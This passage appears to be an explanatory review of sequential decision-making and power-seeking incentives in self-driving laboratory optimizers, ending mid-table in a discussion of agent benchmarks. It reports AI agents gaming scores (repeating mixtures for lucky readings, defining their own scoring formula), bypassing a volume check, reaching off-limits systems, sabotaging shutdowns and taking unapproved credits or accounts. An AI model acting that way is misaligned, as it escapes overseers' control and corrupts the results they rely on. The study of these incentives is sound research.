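The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had an interest in showing that ordinary lookahead performs poorly. Even so, the choice of acquisition function mattered far more than adding a second step of lookahead. The one-step knowledge gradient can value an experiment for what it reveals about other settings, even if the experiment doesn't produce the best result so far. Software can therefore seek information without planning several experiments ahead.

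In principle, exact planning with a correct model can't reduce the expected result. Cheon and colleagues gave their software the exact statistical model that had generated the function, while the Ackley function comes from a fixed formula that such a model only approximates. Two-step methods also approximate the planning. These differences may explain why lookahead helped in one study and not the other, but neither study isolates the cause.

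In a laboratory with a clean reactor, adding lookahead changes which experiments the software runs and in what order. The planner may choose an experiment with a poor yield now to find settings with better yields later. But the futures it simulates contain only settings and results, so it can plan to improve only its data.

### Do more rounds count as a resource?

Learning makes extra rounds more valuable. With U and K as in the first example, one round is worth 1/2, two are worth 13/12 and three are worth 5/3. The second and third rounds add 7/12 each, compared with 1/2 for an optimizer that can only run K. For almost any goal that information helps achieve, having more time to use that information would also help.

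In a bandit, the optimizer cannot change when the loop ends, because no recipe affects it, whether the end is fixed or random. *Reinforcement Learning* interprets the discount rate as a random end, with 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

We can give the two-round example a third option, which earns nothing this round but extends the campaign by two rounds. Choosing it leaves three rounds, worth 5/3, while the best plan without it is worth 13/12. The optimizer should take the extension, and so should an optimizer rewarded for failures. With this option, the example is no longer a bandit problem, as was also the case when a recipe could prevent a shutdown.

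An ordinary stopping rule can have the same effect without anyone adding such an option. Suppose a laboratory allows up to 100 runs but stops early if any yield reaches 90%, and it rewards the software for the total yield. A recipe that reliably gives 89% can earn 89 over 100 runs, while one that gives 91% on the first run ends the campaign with a reward of 0.91. Software that plans ahead would have a reason to avoid the better recipe until the last run. Rewarding it for finding a recipe that meets the target would remove this reason, although its choices would still affect how long the campaign lasts. The number of remaining rounds would also depend on the optimizer's choices if some recipes used up a budget of money or material faster than others.

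## When does a laboratory loop become sequential?

A laboratory loop becomes sequential when one experiment affects a later one through the chemistry, the equipment or the stock of materials. Any such effect invalidates the argument that the future cancels out when an optimizer compares experiments, though not every one gives the optimizer a reason to seek power. The simplest case is a budget that some recipes use up faster than others, because each recipe's results still come from a fixed distribution, as in a bandit problem.

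### A shared budget

Suppose recipe A yields 80% on average and uses 10 ml of a reagent, while recipe B yields 60% and uses 5 ml. The laboratory has 100 ml and time for 12 runs, and the software's reward is the sum of the yields. Running A every time uses up the reagent after ten runs, for a total of 8.0. Running B every time gives a total of 7.2 and leaves 40 ml unused. The best plan is eight runs of A and four of B, for a total of 8.8.

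Mixing a good recipe with a worse one never helps in a true bandit with known averages, but it helps here because a run of A leaves less reagent for later than a run of B does. One more millilitre of reagent adds 0.04 to later reward, so the extra 5 ml that A uses reduces later reward by 0.2. This exactly offsets A's immediate lead of 0.2, so the best plan can begin with either recipe. If there were time for 20 runs, reagent would be the only limit, and the laboratory should run B throughout for a total reward of 12.

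*Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) gives the general form of this problem. Each pull of an arm earns a reward and consumes some amount of each of several resources. The probabilities of these outcomes depend only on the arm and never change. Play stops as soon as consumption of any resource exceeds its budget, and that round earns nothing. Time is one of the resources, and every pull uses the same amount of it.

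*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the name "bandits with knapsacks" to the problem of packing a bag of limited capacity with items that differ in value and size. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which no resource can run out before time does. When another resource can run out first, even a player who has finished exploring may do best by pulling a sequence of different arms, as Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues point out in *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget-Limited Multi-Armed Bandits* (2012).

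The remaining budget is a state in the full sense, since it affects which arm is best now and each pull changes it. When a resource has almost run out, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* recommends choosing, if possible, "safe" arms that cannot end the process on the current round. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (2022) covers resources that can also grow back, and notes that this model implicitly defines an MDP whose state is the list of remaining budgets. If any budget falls below one unit, the only arm available is a "null arm", which earns nothing but lets the budgets recover on average. A laboratory waiting for a reagent delivery is in much the same position.

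### Settings that can only change slowly

In all these budget problems, a recipe has the same distribution of yields whenever the laboratory has enough budget left to run it. Some equipment also limits which settings can follow which. In a flow reactor, for example, pumps push reagents through continuously, and a chemist normally waits for the output to settle before measuring it. A transient flow reactor saves time by changing the inputs gradually and measuring along the way. If the inputs change too fast, the measurements no longer correspond to the settings, so the reactor can't jump from one end of the search space to the other.

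Folch and colleagues treat this as an MDP. The state is the equipment's present settings, and an action is a change to them. The transition function assigns zero probability to any change the equipment can't make. Their method requires these limits in advance. The function f that relates settings to results is unknown, and they model it with a Gaussian process.

The aim is to identify the best settings by the end of the campaign. The software keeps a set *Z* of settings that might still be the best. It drops a setting from *Z* when even an optimistic estimate of that setting's result is lower than a pessimistic estimate for some other setting. It then looks for experiments that would make the remaining candidates easier to tell apart, by minimizing

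U = max Var[f(z) − f(z′) | past and planned experiments]

where the maximum is over pairs of settings *z* and *z′* in *Z*. An experiment can therefore be useful even at settings that have no chance of being the best, if it reduces uncertainty about the difference between two that do.

With 100 settings and ten steps, there could be as many as 10²⁰ paths, far too many to compare. Folch and colleagues avoid this comparison by noticing that U depends on how often the reactor visits each setting, but not on the order. They plan over these visit frequencies, much as Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its visit distribution. The MDP determines which frequencies are possible. Choosing among them is a convex problem, so any plan that small changes can't improve is the best plan overall.

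They solve it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The software starts from a trial plan and calculates how much an extra visit to each setting would reduce U. It uses these reductions as the rewards in an ordinary MDP, finds the best policy for that MDP, and mixes this policy into the plan. Then it recalculates the rewards and repeats. Each time the reactor moves, the software plans again, accounting for the settings already visited. The calculation takes a few seconds, and in the experiments the software planned more than a hundred steps ahead.

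Unlike ordinary lookahead methods, Folch and colleagues' planner chooses a path without simulating the measurements along it, and responds to results only after they arrive. It therefore plans over the state of the equipment but not over its future belief states.

One of their benchmarks was based on the Knorr pyrazole synthesis, a reaction that forms a ring-shaped molecule. The software controls the ratio of reactants and the residence time, which is how long the mixture spends in the reactor. Slowing the flow is easy, but speeding it up can make the readings inaccurate, so the residence time may only stay the same or rise during an episode of ten steps. If there were ten possible residence times, moving straight to the seventh shortest would rule out testing the six shorter ones until the next episode. The loop is therefore sequential within an episode, but every episode starts from the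 same settings.

The planner did better on this benchmark than both a method with no planning and a planner based on expected improvement. In another test, a boat had to find the worst pollution in Lake Ypacarai while avoiding obstacles and finishing at a port. By the second 50-step episode, the planner had identified the most polluted spot in about half of 25 runs. The planner based on expected improvement performed poorly for the first few episodes.

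The advantage was much smaller on standard test functions with a limit on the size of each move, where two simpler methods designed for such limits often performed about as well. Folch and colleagues reply that their approach also handles other kinds of constraint. The results are therefore better evidence for taking movement limits into account than for their particular method.

A previous setting can also affect the next measurement without ruling anything out. When operators tune a free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast electrons, a large change of settings makes the next reading noisier. Folch and colleagues model the noise as

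σ²(x, x′) = s(1 + w‖x − x′‖)

where *x* and *x′* are the old and new settings, and *s* and *w* are constants. Every setting is always available, and its true performance never changes, but a short move gives a more accurate reading. On a simplified simulator of the laser, planning with this noise model performed substantially better than an optimizer that ignored the size of the move.

### Part-processed samples

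Many materials are made in several stages. To make a perovskite solar cell, for example, a laboratory deposits a series of layers, and it can measure the cell's efficiency only when the device is complete. The loop is still a bandit problem if the software fixes every setting in advance and every sample goes through every stage, because each complete recipe is then a single arm and the next sample starts afresh. The loop becomes sequential if the software can examine a sample partway through, set it aside and return to it later.

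Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, developed an optimizer that can do this. They represent the process as a cascade:

hᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) + εᵢ

Here hᵢ is the condition of the sample after stage *i*, xᵢ is the list of settings for that stage, and εᵢ is noise. The result of each stage depends on the condition in which the previous stage left the sample. The software may have data on only part of that condition. For example, it may have data on a film's electrical conductivity but not its microstructure.

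An inventory lists every sample, the stages it has completed and the measurements taken so far. At each step, the software can start a new sample or move an unfinished one to its next stage. The inventory is a state in the MDP sense because it determines which actions are available, and each action changes it. The earlier example of a sample that can be finished or held for later treatment is a small version of the same process.

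The software models the cascade as a chain of Gaussian processes, one for each stage. To predict a final result, it draws many possible outcomes for the first stage, feeds each into the model of the second stage, and repeats this through the last stage. Uncertainty about an early stage therefore carries through to the prediction.

The acquisition function works backwards along the same chain. At the last stage, it is the ordinary expected improvement, given the measurement from the stage before. At every earlier stage *i*, it is the average of the next stage's score over the measurements that this stage might produce:

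αᵢ = E[αᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ₋₁]

where mᵢ₋₁ is the measurement from the previous stage.

Suppose the first stage produces a smooth film 30% of the time and a rough one otherwise. In the second stage, a smooth film has an expected improvement of 4 points and a rough film has one of 0.2. A new sample then scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.34. If a smooth film is already in storage, finishing it scores 4, so the software does that first. If storage holds only a rough film, finishing it scores 0.2, so the software leaves it there and starts a new sample.

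As Torresi and Friederich write it, the formula keeps the later settings fixed while averaging over the earlier measurements. The score for a new sample therefore leaves out some of the benefit of adjusting the second stage to suit the film, even though the software can do this once it has the measurement.

They tested the method on artificial processes, using neural networks to generate stages that were easier or harder to model. They compared it with standard Bayesian optimization, which uses only the final result, and with BOFN, which uses intermediate measurements but has to put every sample through the whole process. In all nine combinations of easy and hard stages, the new method found better results than either for the same cost. BOFN also beat standard Bayesian optimization, so measuring samples partway through was useful even when samples couldn't be stopped early. In a three-stage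 process with half of each intermediate condition hidden, BOFN and standard Bayesian optimization did no better than random search, while the new method made good progress.

Torresi and Friederich also ran four tests on existing data about molecules. In each, the first stage was a cheap estimate of a property, and the second was an accurate calculation or a laboratory measurement. In the test of how molecules interact with water, for instance, they estimated that a simulation would cost a fiftieth as much as the experiment. In three of the four tests, the new method found a molecule in the top 1% at half the cost of standard Bayesian optimization. The exception was the water test, where the new method did best, followed by standard Bayesian optimization and then BOFN.

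None of these tests involved physical samples waiting in storage. The inventory assumes that a sample stays as it was until the software returns to it, whereas a real film might absorb moisture or degrade. The results show that abandoning unpromising candidates early can be very useful, but a working laboratory might gain less.

### When the order of steps matters

AlphaFlow makes decisions partway through an experiment on real samples. Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFlow*, describe it as a self-driving laboratory for chemistry with many steps, guided by reinforcement learning. It grows a shell of cadmium sulfide around tiny crystals of cadmium selenide inside a single droplet. At each step, the software injects one of four liquids:

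- oleylamine, which coats the particles and keeps them dispersed
- sodium sulfide, which supplies sulfur for the shell
- cadmium acetate, which supplies cadmium
- formamide, which washes the particles

With 20 injections, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion.

The order of injections matters because each one changes the surface of the particles and so affects what the next one does. If sodium sulfide goes in without oleylamine, the particles move from their toluene carrier into the formamide, which ends the experiment. Volk and colleagues tried all 64 sequences for the first three injections, and 45% of them ended the experiment. Starting with oleylamine makes the immediate measurements worse but allows the shell to grow later. This choice resembles the can-collecting robot's decision to recharge, which brings no immediate reward.

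The software can't measure the particles' surface directly, so it uses the last four injections as its state. Volk and colleagues accept that this won't always be enough. One model predicts the reward for each injection, and another predicts whether the injection will end the experiment. The software simulates sequences of four injections and multiplies each reward by the probability that the droplet survives to that point, which discounts later rewards. If each injection had an 80% chance of success, a reward after the fourth would count for 41% of its value. When the software simulated fewer steps, its predictions no longer showed the benefit of oleylamine.

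After 920 injections, the software settled on a repeating cycle of five injections: oleylamine, sodium sulfide, formamide, cadmium acetate and oleylamine. The conventional cycle has seven because it includes two washes after each of the shell's ingredients. After six cycles, the new sequence had shifted the particles' absorption peak 26 nanometres further than the conventional one, which indicates more shell growth, and the particles' light emission was 450% higher. Part of this gap came from the starting material. With a solution that the laboratory had used over several weeks, the particles stopped growing after three cycles of the conventional sequence. With a fresh solution, they grew throughout all six cycles under both sequences, but the new sequence still produced brighter particles.

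Volk and colleagues then kept the new sequence and tuned the volume and reaction time of each of its 20 injections, for a total of 40 settings. The volume of the first dose of oleylamine did not noticeably change the immediate reward, but it helped determine whether the experiment would fail two or three injections later.

Volk and colleagues trained a simulator on data from this campaign to compare their approach with Bayesian optimization. The Bayesian optimizer had to choose all 40 settings before each experiment began. In 100 attempts, it never found a combination that got through all 20 injections. The reinforcement learning software found one after four experiments and eventually reached 94% of the best result known for the simulator. The comparison may favour reinforcement learning, because the simulator was trained on experiments that reinforcement learning had chosen. Volk and colleagues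 acknowledge that Bayesian optimization might do better if it could gather its own data.

The two methods used the same simulated chemistry but solved different decision problems. The Bayesian optimizer chose among complete recipes, treating each as a single arm, and started each recipe with a new droplet. AlphaFlow made 20 decisions within each droplet and could respond to what had happened so far. An experiment with many steps can therefore be one choice or a sequence of choices, depending partly on when the software fixes its settings.

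Reinforcement learning has not replaced Bayesian optimization since then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry* applies reinforcement learning to flow reactors, and the review *Autonomous Nanomedicine* presents AlphaFlow as an example of automated multi-step chemistry. But at the end of 2025, Torresi and Friederich still described Bayesian optimization as the most widely used method in self-driving laboratories. The methods they list for multi-stage processes extend Bayesian optimization.

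### Residue, wear and depletion

The equipment can also carry effects over from one sample to the next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that over a long campaign, source materials run down, the surfaces of the reaction chamber change and catalysts become less active. The same heater setting may also stop producing the same temperature at the sample. Some of these changes happen whatever the optimizer does, but others depend on its choices. For example, depositing a thick film uses more source material than depositing a thin one.

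The standard model of a stateless loop has no term for the previous run. With residue, it needs one:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ₋₁) + εᵢ

where r(xᵢ₋₁) is the yield lost to whatever the last run left behind. Suppose a hot recipe yields 80% in a clean reactor and leaves residue that takes 5 points off the next run. A cool recipe yields 77% and leaves no residue. Running the hot recipe every time gives 80% once and 75% from then on, while running the cool recipe every time gives 77%.

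An optimizer that looks only at the next run always chooses the hot recipe, which beats the cool one by 80 to 77 in a clean reactor and by 75 to 72 in a dirty one. An optimizer that plans ahead also counts the 5 points that the hot recipe takes off the following run, discounted by γ. It chooses the cool recipe when 5γ is greater than 3, that is, when γ is above 0.6.

Residue can also mislead a chemist who wants only the best final recipe. If the laboratory tests the cool recipe once, straight after a hot run, it will record a yield of 72% instead of 77%. The software may then abandon a recipe it should have tested again.

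Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise laboratories to record the state of their instruments but not to assume that the optimizer can choose it. The software cannot set a chamber's history, for example. If such a state reliably affects the results, they suggest giving it to the model as context. The model could then learn that a source with many hours of use produces a different film from a new one at the same settings.

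This improves the predictions but doesn't make the optimizer plan ahead. In the residue example, an optimizer given an exact measurement of the residue will still choose the hot recipe every time. Residue, unlike the context in a contextual bandit, depends on the optimizer's own choices. To account for this, the optimizer also needs a model of how each recipe changes the equipment and an objective that includes the results of later runs.

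### Living cultures

A laboratory that grows cells can discard the culture after each run and start again from frozen stock. If it keeps the same culture, each experiment changes the cells that the next one will use. In a chemostat, for instance, fresh nutrient solution flows into a vessel at the same rate as the culture flows out. When the software changes the nutrient mixture, the old mixture washes out gradually. The fraction left after *t* hours is

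e^(−Dt)

where *D* is the fraction of the vessel's volume that flows through each hour. At D = 0.2, 37% of the old mixture is left after five hours and 5% after fifteen.

Waiting long enough between experiments removes nearly all the old nutrients, but it may not undo changes in the cells. Suppose the second mixture favours a fast-growing mutant, which takes over most of the vessel. Going back to the first mixture might not restore the original population, so the same settings could now give a different yield. The state of this loop includes the genetic make-up of the culture, which is harder to measure than temperature or acidity. Starting each run from the same frozen stock would remove the carry-over but take more time.

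### Experiments still running

Laboratories with several pieces of equipment often start a new experiment before the last one has finished. *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments* (Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory with four stages that completes nine experiments this way in the time it would take to do three one after another. But the software then has to choose each experiment without the results of those still in progress.

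Wen and colleagues measured the effect of delayed results with a simulator based on 177 real experiments on conductive coatings. They varied the number of unfinished experiments from zero to seven and averaged performance over 30 trials of 100 observations each. Finding the best coating took more experiments when more results were outstanding. They compared expected improvement, a version of it that allows for noise, and a method that alternates between promising settings and settings far from any already tested. None of the three clearly handled the delay better than the others. On standard test functions, adding more variables to the search hurt performance more than adding delay.

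This kind of delay doesn't make the loop physically sequential, because the unfinished experiments affect only the information available to the optimizer, not the reactor or the coatings that other settings would produce. The belief state therefore has to include a list of experiments without results. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend giving the optimizer this list so that it doesn't propose the same experiment twice.

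Unfinished experiments cause physical carry-over if they occupy equipment that other experiments need. A twelve-hour recipe, for example, takes up furnace time that the laboratory could have used for six two-hour runs. Scheduling software usually deals with such conflicts after the optimizer has made its proposal. An optimizer that ignores running times may keep proposing the long recipe even when short runs would yield more information per day.

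### What laboratories model and what they leave out

A laboratory can run stateless software on equipment with a great deal of carry-over, so the popularity of standard Bayesian optimization does not show how many laboratory loops are stateless. Torresi and Friederich point out that researchers have to adapt and simplify many real experiments to fit the standard form. These changes can remove carry-over, for example by requiring every sample to go through the full process, or merely hide it from the optimizer. The table compares the main kinds of carry-over and how laboratories usually handle them.

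| Feature of the laboratory | What carries over | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reagent, money or material | The amount left | Scheduling software checks that a run is possible; standard optimizers don't plan how to spend the budget, but knapsack methods do |
| Inputs that must change gradually | The present settings | Standard Bayesian optimization ignores it; specialized methods model it |
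| Production in several stages | Part-processed samples | Standard Bayesian optimization puts every sample through the full process, which removes the carry-over between decisions |
| Chemistry in which the order of steps matters | The condition of the sample after earlier steps | Most optimizers treat the whole recipe as one choice; AlphaFlow uses the last four injections as a state |
| Residue, wear and depleted sources | The condition of the equipment | Laboratories may log it or give it to the model as context, but standard optimizers don't plan for it |
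| Cultures kept between runs | Old nutrients, the number of cells and genetic changes | Restarting from frozen stock removes it; a standard optimizer ignores it otherwise |
| Several experiments at once | Missing results and occupied equipment | The optimizer can allow for missing results; scheduling software handles the equipment |

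## Which kinds of state would give an optimizer a reason to seek power?

An optimizer has nothing to gain from power unless its loop is sequential. Even then, most kinds of state that carry over between runs give it little to gain. If the optimizer can undo a change in one run, controlling that change is worth at most one run's reward. An irreversible step gives it a reason to keep its options open, though those options may be only a few recipes. The incentives that Omohundro and Bostrom describe appear when an optimizer's actions can affect whether the loop continues, how much it can spend or what counts as success. These incentives can grow most when the optimizer can also reach money, computers and people beyond the bench, as some language-model agents in laboratories partly can.

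### Settings that the optimizer can change back

Suppose a reactor has five temperature settings in a row, and between runs the software can keep the current setting or move to a neighbouring one. The loop is sequential, because a run at the lowest setting rules out the highest for the next three runs, but the software can always return to an earlier setting.

Turner and colleagues set a limit on how much such a position can matter (proposition 5.5). If two states *s* and *s′* can reach each other in one step with certainty, then

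|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

where *b* and *c* are the lowest and highest possible rewards. An optimizer in *s* can move to *s′* and then do whatever would have been best from there, so starting in the wrong state costs it one step at most. POWER is an average reward per step, and a single step has a weight of only 1 − γ in that average.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring settings differs by at most 0.01. The middle of the dial is two moves from either end, so its POWER differs from theirs by at most 0.02. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the actual difference is about 0.003. The middle has more POWER because every other setting is at most two moves away. Over the whole future, this advantage adds up to about a third of the reward from one perfect run. This optimizer can gain power only by moving closer to the middle of the dial.

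The gap in POWER between two temperature settings shrinks as the discount rate γ approaches 1, because a patient optimizer loses little by starting at the wrong setting. For the laboratory sample, by contrast, a higher discount rate made holding the sample more attractive.

The same reasoning limits the value of a clean reactor. If one wash removes all residue and takes the place of one run, an optimizer with a dirty reactor can always give up that run. Having a clean reactor instead of a dirty one is therefore never worth more than one perfect run. If recovery takes 20 runs, the limit is 20 times as high, so a change that takes very long to reverse can matter almost as much as a permanent one.

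### Steps that the optimizer cannot take back

Now suppose the choice of one arm of the ten-armed bandit is permanent. Recipe 10 might coat the reactor with a catalyst that no one can remove, so every later run has to use recipe 10. With independent, uniform rewards, the optimizer's POWER after choosing this recipe is 1/2, the average of a single reward. After any other recipe, it is still 10/11.

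This large drop makes no difference to an optimizer that already knows the rewards. One time in ten, recipe 10 is the best, and the optimizer loses nothing by choosing it at once because it would have run it every time anyway. The other nine times, it would have avoided recipe 10 even without the coating. The lost options matter only if the optimizer might later choose them.

Changing conditions can give an optimizer a reason to seek power. Suppose each delivery of starting material has a 50% chance of being pure. A coated reactor yields 80% with pure material and 40% with impure material, while an uncoated one yields 65% with either. Coating the reactor when a pure delivery arrives gains 15 points on that run. Afterwards, the coated reactor averages 60%, which is 5 points less than the uncoated one. An optimizer with a discount factor γ above 0.75 should leave the reactor uncoated, because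 the later losses outweigh the immediate gain.

Uncertainty about the recipes has a similar effect. In the earlier two-round example, trying the unknown recipe U first was worth 1/12 more than starting with K, which works half the time. If U is permanent, the optimizer has to run it again even after a failure, when its expected success rate is only 1/3. The two plans are then worth

U first: 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1

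K first: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

The advantage of 1/12 has disappeared. The first run of U still provides the same information, but the optimizer can no longer use it to choose what to run next. If K worked 51% of the time, an optimizer that could switch back should still try U first, while one that could not should avoid U altogether.

The optimizer would now benefit from a way to test U without committing to it. Suppose it can spend one round on a small trial that earns nothing but shows whether U works on that occasion. Choosing between U and K after the trial raises the expected reward per round from 1/2 to 7/12. The trial forgoes an expected reward of 1/2 and gains 1/12 in each later round, so it is worthwhile if more than six rounds follow.

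This is power-seeking in the technical sense, because the optimizer prefers actions that keep more arms available. A careful chemist would do the same before coating a reactor. The preference could still cause trouble if the laboratory wanted the permanent step taken promptly. For example, software told to finish a sample might delay for as long as further tests were likely to yield useful information.

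### Control over the loop itself

Shutdown is irreversible too, and it removes all later rewards instead of a few recipes. The shutdown argument therefore applies to a laboratory loop if the optimizer can affect whether the loop continues. To reduce the probability of shutdown by *p*, an optimizer should be willing to give up an immediate reward of up to

p × γV

where V is the value of being able to continue. Suppose the best recipe yields 80%, for a reward of 0.8 per run, and the loop would otherwise go on indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, γV is 79.2. The optimizer should then sacrifice an entire run if doing so lowers the chance of shutdown by slightly more than one percentage point. At γ = 0.9, γV is 7.2, and the same sacrifice is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by about 11 points. Unlike the value of a good position on the temperature dial, the value of staying in operation keeps growing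 as the optimizer becomes more patient.

Software with a fixed stock of reagent has to plan how to use it, but can't acquire more. In the earlier example with 100 ml of reagent and 12 runs, the best plan earned 8.8. If the software could order more reagent, another 20 ml would raise this to 9.6, because it could then run the better recipe all 12 times. Any reagent beyond that would be useless. But if the software could also extend the campaign to 24 runs, it could use 240 ml in total and earn 19.2. The ability to get more reagent and the ability to extend the campaign therefore make each other more valuable.

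The objective can also be part of the state. Suppose an operator plans to switch the software's goal from yield to purity as soon as yields stop rising. Software that maximizes total yield over the whole campaign, and can predict this switch, might hold back some improvements to postpone it. Gallow's argument for goal preservation has the same structure, since an agent whose goal changes will make later choices that serve its present goal less well. If the switch always came after run 50, the software could not delay it and would not have this reason to hold back improvements.

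### Resources and people beyond the bench

Unlike a bottle of reagent, resources outside the experiment have many uses. Money can buy reagents, instruments or computing time, and a cooperative technician can supply all of these or postpone a shutdown. An optimizer that can acquire such resources therefore has a reason to do so under many different objectives. In a laboratory with a shared budget, this might leave other people with less.

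A typical Bayesian optimizer can't reach any of this, because its only output is the next set of experimental conditions. Language-model agents can have much wider access. King distinguishes self-driving laboratories from agentic scientific systems, which plan research in several steps and write and run code but need not operate physical equipment. Three recent projects combine the two to different degrees.

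*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot mixed three dyes with water to match a target mixture's light absorption at three wavelengths. Each 250-microlitre mixture went into its own well, and the robot used a new pipette tip each time. For each of three targets, the researchers ran one campaign of 48 mixtures with Bayesian optimization and one with Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic.

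Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization took 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. With only one campaign per method and target, this is weak evidence that Claude is the better optimizer. The Bayesian method also chose its first 12 mixtures at random, while Claude began with an even blend and the four pure liquids.

Claude could propose volumes and run Python code in an isolated sandbox, but it couldn't search the web. The prompt labeled the inputs x and the outputs y, so Claude had no indication that it was mixing dyes. Between experiments, it could change its own notes, files and fitted models, but not the liquids, the robot or the number of rounds. Replacing the Bayesian optimizer with a language model therefore added no physical carry-over from one experiment to the next.

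The model still found a way to improve its score without improving the recipe. After concluding that most of the remaining error was noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a better reading by chance. For the third target, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this, but the error did not fall any further. This fault can occur in a true bandit, and measuring the winning mixture several more times would reveal it.

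Qin and colleagues say that extending the agent's control would involve giving it access to the robot's programming interface so that it can design physical workflows. Such an agent might be able to use up pipette tips or leave a plate in the wrong place, and its choices would then affect later experiments.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, the laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next plates. After six rounds over six months, the best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

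Each reaction took place in a new well, so one mixture had little physical effect on the next. A program also checked every design against a list of permitted reagents and volumes, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the equipment. But in its notebook entries, GPT-5 suggested so many additions to the list of reagents that the researchers asked it to rank them, bought the commercially available ones and offered them in later rounds. It also criticized large differences between identical reactions, and the staff changed several of the stock solutions in response.

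GPT-5 could therefore affect its later options by writing to people. In a bandit with uniform rewards, adding an eleventh arm to ten raises the average best reward from 10/11 to 11/12. The gain is less than 0.01 per round, but it lasts as long as the loop does and exists for almost any objective. An optimizer that planned ahead would have a reason to make its suggestions persuasive. The experiment did not test whether GPT-5 had such a plan, and the staff decided which suggestions to follow. When the first new reagents arrived, GPT-5 used them relatively sparingly.

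Starting in the fourth round, the researchers also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, the paper describing the best published recipe, and the code that checked its designs. Results improved sharply in that round, but the staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract just before it, so the experiment does not show how much the wider access contributed.

In one design, GPT-5 tried to change the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for other reagents. The check did not catch this, and the reactions exceeded their intended total volume. Smith and colleagues count this as one of two flawed designs among 480 plates (the other contained a unit-conversion error), and they later corrected the check. The case shows that a constraint in the instructions may not be enforced in the actual loop, though it is hardly evidence of power-seeking.

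In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent responsibility for setting up and supervising Bayesian optimization. The agent writes a program that chooses experiments with an ordinary acquisition function, then monitors the program and steps in when something needs interpreting or changing. It also keeps a memory of practical lessons from earlier campaigns.

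In one test, the agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Its program penalized every failed experiment by recording the angle as 180°, far from the target. The first failure was a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare. The optimizer's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, although the best results so far had come from higher concentrations. Two measurements of feasible mixtures later failed for an unrelated reason, and the program gave them the same penalty.

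The agent eventually identified the problem and proposed a new campaign that treated failed measurements as missing data. After the operator approved, the angle fell to 67.8°, and the agent recommended trying different ingredients instead of continuing. The agent controlled the choice of mixture and had also written the rule that turned each measurement into a score.

The agent had even more influence over the score in a test on a flow reactor. The operator asked for a high yield under greener conditions, and the agent devised its own formula for how green an experiment was, using the amounts of catalyst and reagents and the dose of light. An agent that is optimizing a score and can also define it has a reason to choose a definition that makes high scores easy to get. Here, the formula was similar to one that researchers had designed for earlier campaigns. The operator later dropped the green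 score, and the agent transferred the valid results to a new campaign that optimized yield alone.

The best yield rose from 30.0% in the initial experiments to 58.8% after 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign reached 70.9% but used 50 experiments. Separate software on the robot's computer allowed the agent only one campaign at a time and rejected conditions the reactor couldn't provide. A technician also had to confirm the arrangement of the vials before any chemistry began.

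In the droplet test and in a computer-based search for ligands, the agent recommended stopping or changing course, rather than seeking more rounds, when further experiments seemed unlikely to help. But Müller and colleagues did not test a case in which the agent would score better by prolonging a campaign than by ending it.

| Loop | What the agent could change between experiments | What remained outside its control |
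|---|---|---|
| Dye mixing (Qin and colleagues) | The next mixture, its notes and its fitted models | The liquids, the robot, the target and the 48-mixture limit |
| Protein synthesis (Smith and colleagues) | The next plates and, by making suggestions to staff, the available reagents and stock solutions; later also anything it could do with a computer and internet access | The laboratory protocols and the final decision on new reagents |
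| Campaign management (Müller and colleagues) | The range of conditions searched, the treatment of failures, the scoring formula, the program and its memory | The physical arrangement of vials, the robot's safety checks and steps that needed an operator's approval |

The table describes the access the designers intended. In tests during 2026, agents reached systems that were supposed to be off limits, so the relevant environment is the one an agent can actually affect.

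It is also unclear how far such agents optimize in the sense the theorems require. Müller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured results left agents' performance essentially unchanged. Those agents seem to have relied more on prior knowledge than on the data. Calculating which action would maximize a reward may therefore do little to predict what a language model will do, so researchers have to test its behaviour directly.

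### Tests of language models

Early tests of shutdown resistance were hard to interpret. A 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues found that models often sabotaged a shutdown while solving simple maths problems, but a later analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. If a model is told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, it might disable the shutdown because it misunderstood the instructions rather than because it was trying to stay on.

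*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate these explanations. In each of its seven tasks, an agent working at a computer terminal can follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to run out of credits, and the agent can either reduce the service's usage and request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account that the agent hasn't been assigned, or to tamper with the controls that are about to shut down a machine.

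Every task has eight versions, which differ in features such as whether the rules forbid the shortcut, whether it would help and whether the official procedure works. The researchers ran ten models three times on each version, for 1,680 trials. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows the rates in six of the versions, with 210 trials in each.

| Version | Trials in which the agent took the shortcut |
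|---|---|
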